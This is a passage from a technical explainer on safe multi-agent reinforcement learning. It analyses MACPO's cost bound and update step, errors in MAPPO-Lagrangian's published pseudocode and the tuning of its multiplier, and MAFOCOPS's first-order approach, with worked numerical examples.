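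But their surrogate for agent 1 is still computed as if agent 2 followed its old policy, so the bound fails for small policy changes, which are the kind a trust region produces. If $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.1002, the cost rises by 0.00018, while the bound allows only about 0.000065. The cost grows in proportion to the change in $p$, but the KL divergence grows with its square, so any fixed constant multiplying the divergence gives too small an allowance when the change is small enough.

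A valid bound follows directly from TRPO's if the surrogate uses every agent's new policy:

$$J^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol\pi}) \le J^i_j(\boldsymbol\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\ \mathbf{a}\sim\bar{\boldsymbol\pi}}\big[A^i_j(s,\mathbf{a})\big] + \tilde\nu^i_j\sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),$$

where $\tilde\nu^i_j$ uses the largest advantage over joint actions. For the move to $p = 0.2$, the surrogate is $0.2 \times 0.81 - 0.8 \times 0.09 = 0.09$, exactly the true rise. The telescoping sum also works for costs, so it splits this surrogate into one term per agent, and each agent can check the running total during its turn. The drawback is the extra work. Agent 2 now has to check agent 1's budget as well as its own, and the cost critic has to evaluate joint actions. With ten agents and one cost each, a round needs 100 cost checks instead of 10.

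### The update that MACPO computes

Algorithm 1 needs exact advantages in every state, so it is unusable with neural networks. The practical MACPO algorithm approximates it and never computes $\nu^i_j$ at all. One round goes as follows:

1. The team runs its current policies to collect a batch of episodes. A global critic supplies reward advantages for the joint actions, and a separate critic for each own cost supplies advantages for the action of the agent that incurs it.
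2. The algorithm draws a random order of agents.
3. For the agent whose turn it is, the algorithm estimates the gradient $g$ of the reward surrogate, the gradient $b$ of each cost surrogate, and the Hessian $H$ of the average KL divergence. The Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives, and here it measures how much the policy changes when the network's parameters move in a given direction.
4. The algorithm solves a simplified problem for the best parameter step and then shortens the step if it fails a check on the sampled data.
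5. If there is no acceptable step, the agent takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.
6. The algorithm adjusts the reward advantages for this agent's change and moves to the next agent.

After the last agent's turn, the algorithm fits the critics to the batch and starts again.

#### Telling the next agent what has changed

All agents learn from the same batch, which the old policies produced. To account for earlier updates, MACPO multiplies each sampled reward advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the earlier agent's action:

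$$M^{h+1}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{\pi^{h}_{\text{new}}(a^{h}|o^{h})}{\pi^{h}_{\text{old}}(a^{h}|o^{h})}\,M^{h}(s,\mathbf{a}), \qquad M^1(s,\mathbf{a}) = A(s,\mathbf{a}),$$

where $o^h$ is what agent $h$ observes. Actions that the earlier agents now take more often get more weight.

In the example of the two cars at the junction, suppose the team earns 1 if exactly one car drives on and 0 otherwise. Car 1 drives on half the time and car 2 drives on 40% of the time. For car 1, driving on has an advantage of $+0.1$, because car 2 usually waits. For car 2, both actions have an advantage of 0, because car 1 is equally likely to drive on or wait. Now suppose car 1's update raises its probability of driving on to 0.6. Samples in which it drove on get a weight of 1.2, and those in which it waited get 0.8. With these weights, car 2's advantage is $+0.1$ for waiting and $-0.1$ for driving on, so car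 2 learns to give way, which it would not learn from the same batch without the weights.

*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) uses the same ratio, multiplied across all earlier agents. This product becomes noisier as the team grows. Suppose each agent's policy is a bell curve and each update moves its mean far enough to give a KL divergence of 0.01. The standard deviation is then about 0.14 for a single ratio, 0.44 for the product of nine ratios, and 2.5 for the product of 99, so a few samples dominate the last agent's gradient in a large team.

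In the published pseudocode, MACPO applies this ratio only to reward. The cost gradient uses the agent's own-cost advantage without the ratio, and the practical constraint leaves out the allowance for other agents' moves. If agent 2's update raises agent 1's cost, the increase shows up only in the next batch. Only agent 1 then has to respond, even if agent 2 is the one that could lower the cost.

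#### Finding the step

Let $x$ be the change in the agent's parameters and $d = J^i_j - c^i_j$ its present cost minus the budget. For one cost, the simplified problem is

$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad d + b^\top x \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The reward and cost are linear in $x$, and the KL divergence is quadratic. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes for the single-agent case, the reward surrogate matches the true return in value and gradient at the current policy, so this approximation is good for small enough steps.

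The vector $x$ has as many entries as the policy network has parameters, which makes a direct search expensive. MACPO solves the dual problem instead, where the unknowns are a price $\mu$ on policy change and a price $\lambda$ on each cost. For one cost there is a closed formula. Write $q = g^\top H^{-1} g$, $r = g^\top H^{-1} b$ and $s = b^\top H^{-1} b$. If the cost limit restricts the step, then

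$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - d^2/s}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r + \mu d}{s}, \qquad x = \frac{1}{\mu}H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

Otherwise $\lambda$ is zero and the step is the one TRPO would take. Like CPO, MACPO solves for $\lambda$ afresh at every update.

For a network with 10,000 parameters, $H$ has 100 million entries. MACPO avoids inverting it by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds $H^{-1}v$ for a vector $v$ by multiplying $H$ by a series of other vectors. Software can compute those products without storing $H$.

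A two-parameter example shows how the step changes with the cost. Let $H$ be the identity matrix, $g = (1,1)$, $b = (1,0)$ and $\delta = \tfrac12$, so the step's length is at most 1. Increasing either parameter raises reward equally, but increasing the first also raises cost.

| Cost relative to budget | Price $\lambda$ | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
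| 1 below | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| 0.5 below | 0.42 | (0.50, 0.87) | +1.37 | +0.50 |
| At budget | 1 | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| 0.5 above | 1.58 | (−0.50, 0.87) | +0.37 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 above | no solution | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

When its cost is well below the budget, the agent takes the unconstrained step. When the cost is at the budget, it changes only the second parameter. When the cost is 0.5 above the budget, it can still bring the predicted cost back to the limit and earn more reward.

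The formula relies on approximations, so MACPO checks the full step against the batch using a backtracking line search. If the step fails to improve the sampled reward surrogate or violates the sampled cost constraint, the algorithm multiplies it by a factor below 1 and tries again, up to a set number of times.

#### Recovering from an infeasible point

In the last row of the table, the cost is 1.5 above its budget and no step of length 1 can reduce it by more than 1. The agent then ignores reward and moves in the direction that lowers its predicted cost fastest:

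$$x = -\alpha^k\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

where $\alpha^k$ is the shortening factor from the line search. If the predictions are right, the cost is 0.5 above budget after this step, and the next update can improve reward again. Gu and colleagues give this formula for an agent with one cost. With several, a step that lowers one cost can raise another, so the designer needs another rule.

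Recovery can also go wrong when the agent that incurs the cost can't influence it. In the hazard game, agent 1's true cost gradient is zero, but an estimate from a finite batch will contain some noise. The square root in the formula rescales even a very small gradient to a full-size step. Once over budget, agent 1 no longer learns from reward and may take large steps in random directions unless the line search rejects them. If one agent recovers at every update while its cost stays flat, an engineer should check whether another agent controls that cost.

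### What the approximations give up

Even if the cost bound were correct, the guarantee in Theorem 4.4 would not apply to practical MACPO. The linear cost prediction misses curvature, which matters most when the cost is already at its budget. Suppose the true cost in the two-parameter example also rises by 0.3 times the square of the second parameter's change. The step (0, 1) then overshoots the budget by 0.3, and half the step still overshoots by 0.075. If the sampled surrogate captures this curvature and the implementation allows no tolerance, every shortened step fails the check, and the agent goes into recovery even though its cost was within budget. The surrogate also uses states the old policies visited, so the line search can't detect a hazard that only the new policies would reach.

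Any estimate from samples can miss rare events. If one episode in 1,000 contains a crash, about 98% of batches of 20 episodes contain none. The measured cost is then zero and, without help from the critic, the agents can't learn anything about crashes from that batch.

Averaging the KL divergence also allows large policy changes in rare states. A KL divergence of 5 in a state that makes up one step in 1,000 adds only 0.005 to the average, which fits within a limit of 0.01. A divergence of 5 can turn a policy that always brakes in that state into one that brakes less than 1% of the time. The theoretical procedure prevents this by limiting the largest divergence over all states.

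The theorem also assumes that the starting policies meet the limits, which freshly initialised networks may well not do. Gu and colleagues started from unsafe policies in their simulated robot tests and report that MACPO quickly learned to meet the limits, but the theorem doesn't cover that initial learning period. Zheng and colleagues also state that sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches leave practical updates without a guarantee on every trajectory.

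### Passing a shared cost from agent to agent

When a cost is caused by the whole team, each agent's update must account for how much of the budget the earlier updates have used. Okawa, Dan and colleagues designed information-sharing constrained policy optimisation (IsCPO) for such global costs in 2023. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, IsCPO updates separate policies in random order, like MACPO, and each agent passes optimisation information to those after it so that their updates can allow for the earlier ones' effect on the shared constraint.

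Suppose a team's cost is 3 below its shared budget, and each of two agents has found a step that would raise that cost by 2. Either step alone fits the budget, but together they exceed it by 1. If the second agent's update accounts for the 2 that the first has used, it is limited to steps that add at most 1. In the linear approximation, this means replacing the current excess $d$ with $d + b_1^\top x_1$, where $b_1$ is the first agent's cost gradient and $x_1$ is the step it took.

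Zheng and colleagues write MACPO's own step for a shared cost in a similar way, using cost surrogates that account for the preceding updates. This also suggests a remedy for the hazard game. If the designer treats agent 1's cost as shared and estimates the cost advantage of joint actions, agent 2's cost gradient is no longer zero, and its update has to respect the budget.

When agents share a cost limit and update in turn, the first agent can use up all the room under the limit for a small gain in reward, leaving none for an agent that would have gained more. A random order spreads this advantage among the agents over many rounds, but it doesn't direct the room to those that would gain the most from it. Zheng and colleagues point out that MACPO and IsCPO coordinate the agents' updates without dividing the cost of a violation according to each agent's influence on it.

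## Updating agents with multipliers: MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian starts from the same constrained problem as MACPO but penalizes cost instead of imposing a hard limit. Each agent subtracts its multiplier times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, takes ordinary PPO steps on the result, and adjusts the multiplier. The code is short, but the published pseudocode contains an error that disables the penalty, and the published learning rate is so low that the multiplier may act as little more than a fixed penalty weight.

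### From a hard limit to a price

In MACPO, agent $h$ maximises its reward surrogate $L^h$ subject to limits on its cost surrogates $L^h_j$ and on the KL divergence. Let $d_j$ be the present excess of cost $j$ over its budget. Gu and colleagues move the cost limits into the objective:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\hat\pi^h}\ \Big[L^h(\bar\pi^{1:h-1},\hat\pi^h) - \sum_j \lambda_j\big(L^h_j(\hat\pi^h)+d_j\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\hat\pi^h)\le\delta.$$

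The reward and cost surrogates average over the same states, so one penalised advantage can replace them:

$$A^{h,(\lambda)} = A^h(s,a^{1:h-1},a^h) - \sum_j \lambda_j A^h_j(s,a^h).$$

PPO's clipping then takes the place of the KL limit. With $r$ for the ratio of the new to the old probability of agent $h$'s action, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r\,A^{h,(\lambda)},\ \operatorname{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A^{h,(\lambda)}\big)\Big].$$

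Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. At a multiplier of 0.5, the penalised advantage is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, and the robot learns to take the shortcut more often. At 0.78, the penalised advantage is $2 - 2.34 = -0.34$, and the robot learns to avoid the shortcut.

In the text of their paper, Gu and colleagues also subtract $\lambda_j d_j$ from the advantage of every action, but their pseudocode leaves this term out. Leaving it out is better because subtracting the same number from every advantage, which has no effect on average without clipping, does have one with clipping. If the excess $d_j$ is 10 and the multiplier $\lambda_j$ is 0.78, every advantage falls by 7.8, so even a good action usually has a negative advantage. The effects of this shift on different actions cancel on average at first, but they stop cancelling once clipping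 removes some of them.

### Algorithm 3, line by line

The pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian is Algorithm 3 in the paper. The algorithm uses generalised advantage estimation, which combines the critic's predictions with the rewards or costs in the data.

| Lines | Operation |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Set the step sizes and create a policy for each agent, a global reward critic and a critic for each cost |
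| 4–6 | Run the joint policy, store the data and sample a batch |
| 7–8 | Estimate the reward advantage of joint actions and each agent's cost advantages |
| 9–10 | Draw a random order of agents and set $M$ to the reward advantage |
| 11–12 | Begin an agent's turn with its current policy and set its multipliers to 0 |
| 13 | Subtract the multipliers times the cost advantages from $M$ |
| 14–16 | Begin the inner loop and take one gradient step on the clipped objective |
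| 17–20 | Estimate each excess cost and the gradient for its multiplier |
| 21–24 | Move each multiplier, keep it at 0 or above, and repeat from line 15 until the loop ends |
| 25–27 | Save the policy, multiply $M$ by this agent's probability ratio and go to the next agent |
| 28–30 | Fit the critics and start the next round |

The ratio in line 26 multiplies the unpenalised $M$, so one agent's multipliers don't affect the next agent's objective. Like MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian doesn't correct the cost advantages for agents that have already updated.

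Lines 17 to 23 amount to the following update, where $\alpha_\lambda$ is the multiplier's learning rate:

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_j + \alpha_\lambda\big[(1-\gamma)\,d_j + \text{average of } r\,A^h_j\big]\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the excess before the update, and the second is the predicted change from the agent's new policy. The excess is a discounted total and the second term is a per-step average, so the factor $1-\gamma$ puts them in the same unit. As printed, line 19 sums the second term over the episode instead of averaging it. In a 1,000-step episode, this makes the term 1,000 times too large relative to the excess, so an implementer should use the average.

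### A penalty that never acts

Line 12 of Algorithm 3 sets the multipliers to 0, and line 13 uses them to compute the penalised advantage, which therefore equals the plain reward advantage. The inner loop then updates the multipliers but never recomputes the advantage, and the next turn resets the multipliers to 0. An implementation that follows the algorithm exactly as printed is HAPPO, because the multipliers have no effect.

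Moving line 13 inside the loop lets the penalty act, but the reset still keeps it tiny. The settings table in the paper gives a multiplier learning rate of 0.001 and 5 PPO epochs, meaning five passes through the inner loop. Take an agent whose discounted cost is 10 over budget, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and ignore the predicted change. One multiplier step adds

$$0.001 \times (1 - 0.99) \times 10 = 0.0001.$$

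The first policy step uses a multiplier of 0 and the fifth uses 0.0004. The multiplier grows slowly even in the worst case. In Gu and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, an agent incurs a cost of at most 1 per time step, so its discounted cost can't exceed 100 and the excess over the limit can't add more than 0.001 to the multiplier per policy step.

There is a rationale for resetting the multiplier, since each agent's turn is a new constrained problem with its own best multiplier. MACPO also recalculates its multiplier every turn, but it uses a formula, while MAPPO-Lagrangian has only five small steps to find the right value.

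The same settings table lists a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78, which doesn't appear in Algorithm 3. It is most likely the multiplier's starting value, which would contradict line 12. The table below compares the possible versions for an agent that stays 10 over budget. The last column applies if the code adjusts the multiplier after every mini-batch. The settings divide the data into 40 mini-batches, so this would allow 200 steps per turn.

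| Multiplier | After one turn, 5 steps | After 100 rounds, 5 steps each | After 100 rounds, 200 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets to 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Starts at 0 and persists | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Resets to 0.78 | 0.7805 | 0.7805 | 0.80 |
| Starts at 0.78 and persists | 0.7805 | 0.83 | 2.78 |

A hundred rounds is 1.6 million environment steps at the published batch size of 16,000. A persistent multiplier that starts at 0 would need 7,800 multiplier steps to reach 0.78. That takes 25 million environment steps at five multiplier steps per round but only 624,000 at 200 per round, so two engineers following the same settings table could train very different teams.

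MAPPO-Lagrangian behaves like a fixed penalty whenever the multiplier's total movement is small compared with its starting value. This is always the case if the multiplier resets to 0.78, and nearly the case over 100 rounds if it persists with five steps per round. The budget then has almost no influence on what the team learns. A simple test is to train two teams with very different budgets that both bind. If the teams end at the same cost, the penalty is in effect fixed. Such a team may still meet its budget, but only because the starting value happened to suit the task.

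Later papers leave it unclear which version the name refers to. Zheng and colleagues state that their MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline follows Algorithm 3 and resets the multipliers at each agent's turn. But in their traffic task it spent about 1% as much time over the limit as MAPPO, so its penalty must have been far stronger than the first row of the table suggests. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains MAPPO-Lagrangian teams in order to attack them, describes sequential updates and a multiplier that follows the measured violation, but doesn't mention a reset.

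Libraries for single agents use persistent multipliers. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms for single agents and teams. SafePO's guide to the single-agent versions, *Lagrangian Methods*, describes creating the multiplier once, updating it after each round of data, and then using the new value to compute the penalised advantage. The PPO-Lagrangian code in OmniSafe, another library, also updates the multiplier before the policy. The policy update therefore uses a multiplier that has already been adjusted for any violation in the same batch.

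SafePO also includes a multi-agent version, MAPPOLag, and keeps each algorithm in its own file. Before using any implementation, an engineer should check where the code creates the multiplier and where it builds the penalised advantage. If the code creates the multiplier inside the agent loop, the multiplier resets. If it builds the advantage outside the inner loop, changes to the multiplier have no effect until the advantage is next built.

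### What a persistent multiplier remembers

A multiplier that persists across batches adds up past excesses over the cost limit, while one that is reset for each batch reflects only the current excess. This difference determines whether the team's cost can settle at the limit.

The warehouse robots' pace and expected number of bumps are both $(20-\lambda)/2$, and their persistent multiplier settled at 12, which held them to their budget of 4 bumps. If the multiplier instead resets to 0 every round and reaches 1 for each bump over budget, the multiplier and the pace are consistent only at 8 bumps, where the excess of 4 gives a multiplier of 4. If it reaches 10 for each excess bump, they are consistent at 5 bumps. A stronger response reduces the excess but can't eliminate it, because a multiplier that starts from 0 falls back to 0 when the excess does. A reset multiplier can hold the robots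 at their budget only if it resets to 12, which the designer would have to know in advance.

Keeping the multiplier's value from batch to batch also helps with rare events, which most batches don't contain. If the multiplier changes in small steps, it averages over many batches, whereas resetting it discards the information from earlier ones.

The drawback is that a persistent multiplier can stay high long after the agents have become safe. Suppose a cost stays 10 over its budget of 5 for 100 rounds, for a total excess of 1,000. Even if the cost then drops to 0, it is only 5 under budget, so the multiplier needs 200 rounds to return to where it started. A smaller budget makes the multiplier rise faster and fall much more slowly. With a budget of 0.2, which Gu and colleagues gave MACPO on their Ant tasks, the multiplier would need 5,000 rounds to recover from the same total excess.

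The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learning a policy and a multiplier together can cause oscillation. It cites a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who adjust the multiplier with PID control, the standard method for thermostats and motors. Their multiplier responds to the accumulated excess over the cost limit, the current excess and how fast the cost is changing. The last two make it react before a large total has built up.

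### Step size, starting value and cap

A multiplier's learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing the optimiser and the unit of cost. SafePO starts the multiplier at 0.001 and updates it with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, at a learning rate of 0.035. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) points out that Adam's first step on a multiplier depends only on the sign of the excess. On that step, the multiplier rises by the learning rate whether the agent is 1 or 100 over budget.

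If the excess stays constant, later steps are also the size of the learning rate, and SafePO's multiplier reaches 0.78 after 23 updates. At the same rate, a single plain gradient step would add 0.875 to the multiplier in SafePO's example, where the episode cost is 50 and the budget is 25.

Adam also has momentum. Suppose a cost has been over budget by a constant amount for a long time and then falls under budget by the same amount. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the multiplier keeps rising for six more updates before it starts to fall.

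Zheng and colleagues compared Adam with steps proportional to the excess, using versions of their own method that divide a shared cost equally among the agents. Two of their tasks, navigating within communication range and transporting a package past one obstacle, were described earlier. In the traffic task, six regions send vehicles through a shared core that must not become too full.

| Task and type of cost | Measure | Proportional steps | Adam |
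|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, peak cost | Time over the limit, relative to MAPPO | 0.5% | 100% |
| Traffic, step cost | Time over the limit, relative to MAPPO | 0.004% | 98.5% |
| Navigation, step cost | Episodes with unbroken connection | 90% | 12% |
| Transport, step cost | Episodes without a violation | 58% | 59% |

With Adam, the traffic controllers hardly reduced congestion. This is probably because the core can exceed its limit by a large amount, which makes proportional steps larger but not Adam's. Adam did better in navigation, where the agents reached their goal in 61% of episodes, compared with 13% with proportional steps, which had made them too cautious to travel.

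The multiplier's starting value determines what the agents learn first. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shields that block unsafe actions, starts the multiplier in its PPO-Lagrangian baseline at 10 or 100, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a cap of 100. When it starts at 100, the multiplier can only fall, and the agent learns to avoid cost long before it learns to earn reward. With SafePO's starting value of 0.001, the agent pursues reward almost freely until the multiplier has risen. OmniSafe's *Case Study* attributes the large swings in PPO-Lagrangian's cost to the difficulty of choosing the starting value and the learning rate.

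Another option is to update the logarithm of the multiplier, so that each step changes the multiplier by a percentage. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in a baseline that combines a multiplier with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data. On velocity tasks, the multiplier starts at 0.001 and is updated by Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, so a typical step changes it by about 0.01%. At that pace, reaching 0.78 would take roughly 67,000 updates. A multiplier updated this way can never be exactly 0, so a small penalty remains even when the cost is far below budget.

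A cap keeps the multiplier from growing without limit when the agents can't meet the budget, but a cap that is too low can prevent them from meeting a budget that is within reach. Zheng and colleagues use a cap of 2 for the robots' own costs in one set of tasks. The same cap would leave the warehouse robots at 9 bumps, because they need a multiplier of 12. If a multiplier stays at its cap while the cost is over budget, the designer should raise the cap or check whether any policy can meet the budget. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* has no cap by default.

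Zheng and colleagues also divide the excess by the budget before updating the multiplier. If a team's cost is twice its budget, the multiplier rises by the learning rate, whatever the unit of cost. The same learning rate can therefore be used for several costs, but the budget must be positive, and a very small budget leads to very large steps.

### Normalising the advantages

PPO code often rescales advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When reward and cost have separate advantages, the multiplier's effect depends on whether the code rescales them before or after combining them. Suppose reward advantages have a standard deviation of 50 and cost advantages have one of 0.1. If the code rescales each kind separately and then applies a multiplier of 0.78, the effective weight on cost is $0.78 \times 50/0.1 = 390$ units of reward per unit of cost. If crashes become rarer and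 the standard deviation of the cost advantages drops to 0.01, this weight rises to 3,900 without any change in the multiplier.

Zheng and colleagues subtract first and then rescale the combined advantage, which leaves the coefficient at 0.78. Algorithm 3 doesn't specify the order, so it isn't safe to reuse its coefficient of 0.78 in another implementation.

SafePO also divides the penalised advantage by $1+\lambda$:

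$$\frac{A - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.78$, this gives reward a weight of 56% and cost a weight of 44%. At $\lambda = 99$, reward has a weight of 1%. The trade-off between them is unchanged, but the policy gradient no longer grows with the multiplier.

SafePO can also normalise observations, rewards and costs in the environment. According to its guide, normalising observations consistently improved results, while normalising rewards sometimes made them worse. If the code normalises costs, the multiplier update should still compare the budget with the original cost.

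### Which cost moves the multiplier

Algorithm 3 averages the cost critic's output over every state in the batch, whereas the constraint concerns discounted cost from the start of an episode. The two can differ widely, even if the critic is exact. For one crash in a 1,000-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$:

| Time of the crash | Discounted cost from the start | Average critic output |
|---|---|---|
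| First step | 1 | 0.001 |
| After 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.064 |
| After 500 steps | 0.007 | 0.099 |

A crash at the start barely raises the average, because only one state precedes it. For a crash after the first few hundred steps, the average is close to a tenth of the plain episode cost. To limit the formal discounted cost, a designer should average the critic's output over initial states only.

The critic also needs time to learn. A new network usually outputs values near 0, so at first every agent appears to be well under budget, and a multiplier that starts at 0 stays there. SafePO and OmniSafe avoid this by using the measured cost of recent episodes. Measured cost is noisier in small batches, but it is directly comparable to a per-episode budget and unaffected by errors in the critic. For most teams it is the better signal for the multiplier, though the policy update still needs the critic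 to estimate cost advantages.

### Compared with MACPO

MAPPO-Lagrangian has no counterpart to MACPO's line search or recovery step. If an update raises reward enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra cost, the agent makes it, even when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. In their abstract, Gu and colleagues attribute guarantees on reward and cost to both methods, but the theorem concerns the idealised Algorithm 1, and its cost bound is faulty. Zheng and colleagues state that clipping and a limited number of gradient steps don't keep every update within the cost limit.

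MAPPO-Lagrangian needs no Hessian, so an engineer can add it to existing PPO code in a few lines. It also extends more easily than MACPO to several costs per agent. Each cost adds one critic, one multiplier and one term in the penalised advantage.

In the original tests, MACPO's cost fell steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian had some violations early in training. Gu and colleagues explain that five gradient steps may be too few to solve the constrained problem at that stage, and suggest taking more. This would help only partly, because more steps let the policy adapt further to the current multiplier but barely change the multiplier itself at the published learning rate. Even 50 steps with cost 10 above the limit would raise it by only 0.005. To reduce early violations, an engineer should first try a higher starting value or a higher learning rate for the multiplier.

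## Cheaper updates and larger teams

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian take a lot of computation when the team is large. Both update the agents one after another and train critics on the whole state, and MACPO also needs second-order information at every step. Later methods avoid some of this computation, but they usually need an extra assumption or give a weaker guarantee.

### What grows with the team

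Sequential updates take time in proportion to the number of agents. If MAPPO-Lagrangian takes 200 gradient steps in each agent's turn, which its published settings allow, a round takes 2,000 steps for ten agents and 20,000 for a hundred. Extra processors can speed up each step, but they can't run the turns in parallel, because each agent's update uses the probability ratios of the agents updated before it.

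MACPO takes only one step per turn, but that step requires a lot of computation. Suppose the conjugate gradient method needs ten products with the Hessian to find $H^{-1}g$ and another ten to find $H^{-1}b$. Each product takes at least as much computation as an ordinary gradient over the whole batch, so an agent with one cost does the equivalent of more than 20 gradient computations before the line search begins. Five passes of PPO over the same batch take the equivalent of about five. The products also use more memory, because the software has to differentiate the gradient itself and keep its intermediate results.

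The critics grow fastest as agents are added. Suppose each agent's state has 20 numbers and each critic has 128 units in its first layer. Ten agents with one cost each need 11 critics with 200 inputs, which makes about 280,000 weights in the first layers alone. A hundred agents need 101 critics with 2,000 inputs, or about 26 million weights. Every agent's state must also reach the trainer at every time step, which is easy in a simulator but can overload the radio network of a real fleet.

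### MAFOCOPS: the best policy first, then the network

Zhao, Yang and colleagues introduced MAFOCOPS in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2023) as a simpler alternative to MACPO. It removes the second-order step but still updates agents one at a time and uses central critics. In each agent's turn, it first finds the best policy, ignoring whether a neural network can represent it, and then moves the network towards that policy.

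For the first step, let $\eta(s,a)$ be the agent's reward advantage, averaged over the new policies of the agents that have already updated. With one cost, the penalised advantage is $B = \eta - \lambda A_C$. The agent maximises it with a charge $\tau$ on policy change:

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,B(s,a) - \tau\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\Big].$$

The paper writes $\lambda$ for the charge and $\nu$ for the multiplier, which matters to anyone who compares the formulas with code. Without a network, the probabilities in one state don't constrain those in another, so each state is a separate problem. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't help, so $B - \tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

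$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The derivation needs the KL divergence in the order shown, from new policy to old. The paper's definition of the trust region prints the opposite order, which would lead to a different formula.

The coefficient $\tau$ acts as a temperature. A low value makes the policy nearly always choose the best action, while a high value keeps it close to the old policy. Suppose a warehouse robot takes a shortcut half the time and a detour the other half. The shortcut has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.4, and the detour has a reward advantage of −0.5 and a cost advantage of −0.4.

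| Multiplier | Penalised advantage of the shortcut | Chance of the shortcut at $\tau = 1$ | At $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 88% |
| 2 | −0.3 | 35% | 0.2% |

The solution is only nearly closed-form because $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are still unknown. They minimise

$$\tau\delta + \lambda(c - J_C) + \tau\,\mathbb{E}_s[\log Z(s)],$$

and $Z(s)$ requires a sum or integral over all actions, which is hard when a robot has many joints. MAFOCOPS therefore fixes the temperature before training, after a search over several values. A fixed temperature no longer guarantees that $\pi^*$ lies inside the trust region. In the top row of the table, the move at $\tau = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of 0.69, far beyond a limit of 0.01.

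#### Projection onto the network

The network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the best policy may have two peaks, while a network that outputs a single bell curve has one. In the second step, MAFOCOPS looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the KL divergence from $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi^*$. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

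$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{old}})\big] - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,B\big] + \mathbb{E}_s[\log Z(s)],$$

where $r$ is the ratio of new to old probability. The last term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the troublesome $Z$ drops out of the gradient, and ordinary mini-batch training is enough.

Multiplying the equation by $-\tau$ shows that the network maximises $\mathbb{E}[rB]$ minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. This objective is MAPPO-Lagrangian's penalised advantage with a KL penalty instead of clipping. The projection is an approximation, although Zhao, Yang and colleagues say MAFOCOPS outperforms MACPO because it has no approximation error.

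Two safeguards compensate for the fixed temperature. A state contributes to the gradient only while its own KL divergence is at most $\delta$, and the agent's turn ends early if the average divergence exceeds $\delta$. The per-state check helps limit large policy changes in rare states, which MACPO's average can miss, but it can't rule them out. Updates for other states still change the network's output in an excluded state, and that state's KL penalty no longer pulls the output back toward the old policy.

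#### The multiplier and the missing term

The derivative of the minimised expression with respect to $\lambda$ is

$$(c - J_C) - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\ a\sim\pi^*}[A_C(s,a)].$$

The second term is the change in cost that the new policy would bring. MAFOCOPS sets it to zero, on the grounds that cost advantages average exactly zero under the old policy and that the new one is close to it. This leaves a rule that moves the multiplier by current cost minus budget:

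$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(J_C - c))\big).$$

Without the second term, the multiplier reacts late. If the cost is 4.9 against a budget of 5 and the update will add 0.3, the full derivative raises the multiplier by $0.2\alpha$, while the simplified rule lowers it by $0.1\alpha$ and raises it only after the next batch has a measured cost above 5. But the simplified rule is simple and can use costs measured in the collected episodes. The cap seems to matter little, as reward fell by 6.7% on average when Zhao, Yang and colleagues removed it.

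In tests, MAFOCOPS also ran faster and used less memory than MACPO, especially with more agents. The tests covered only tasks with one cost per agent, so how it behaves with several costs is an open question.

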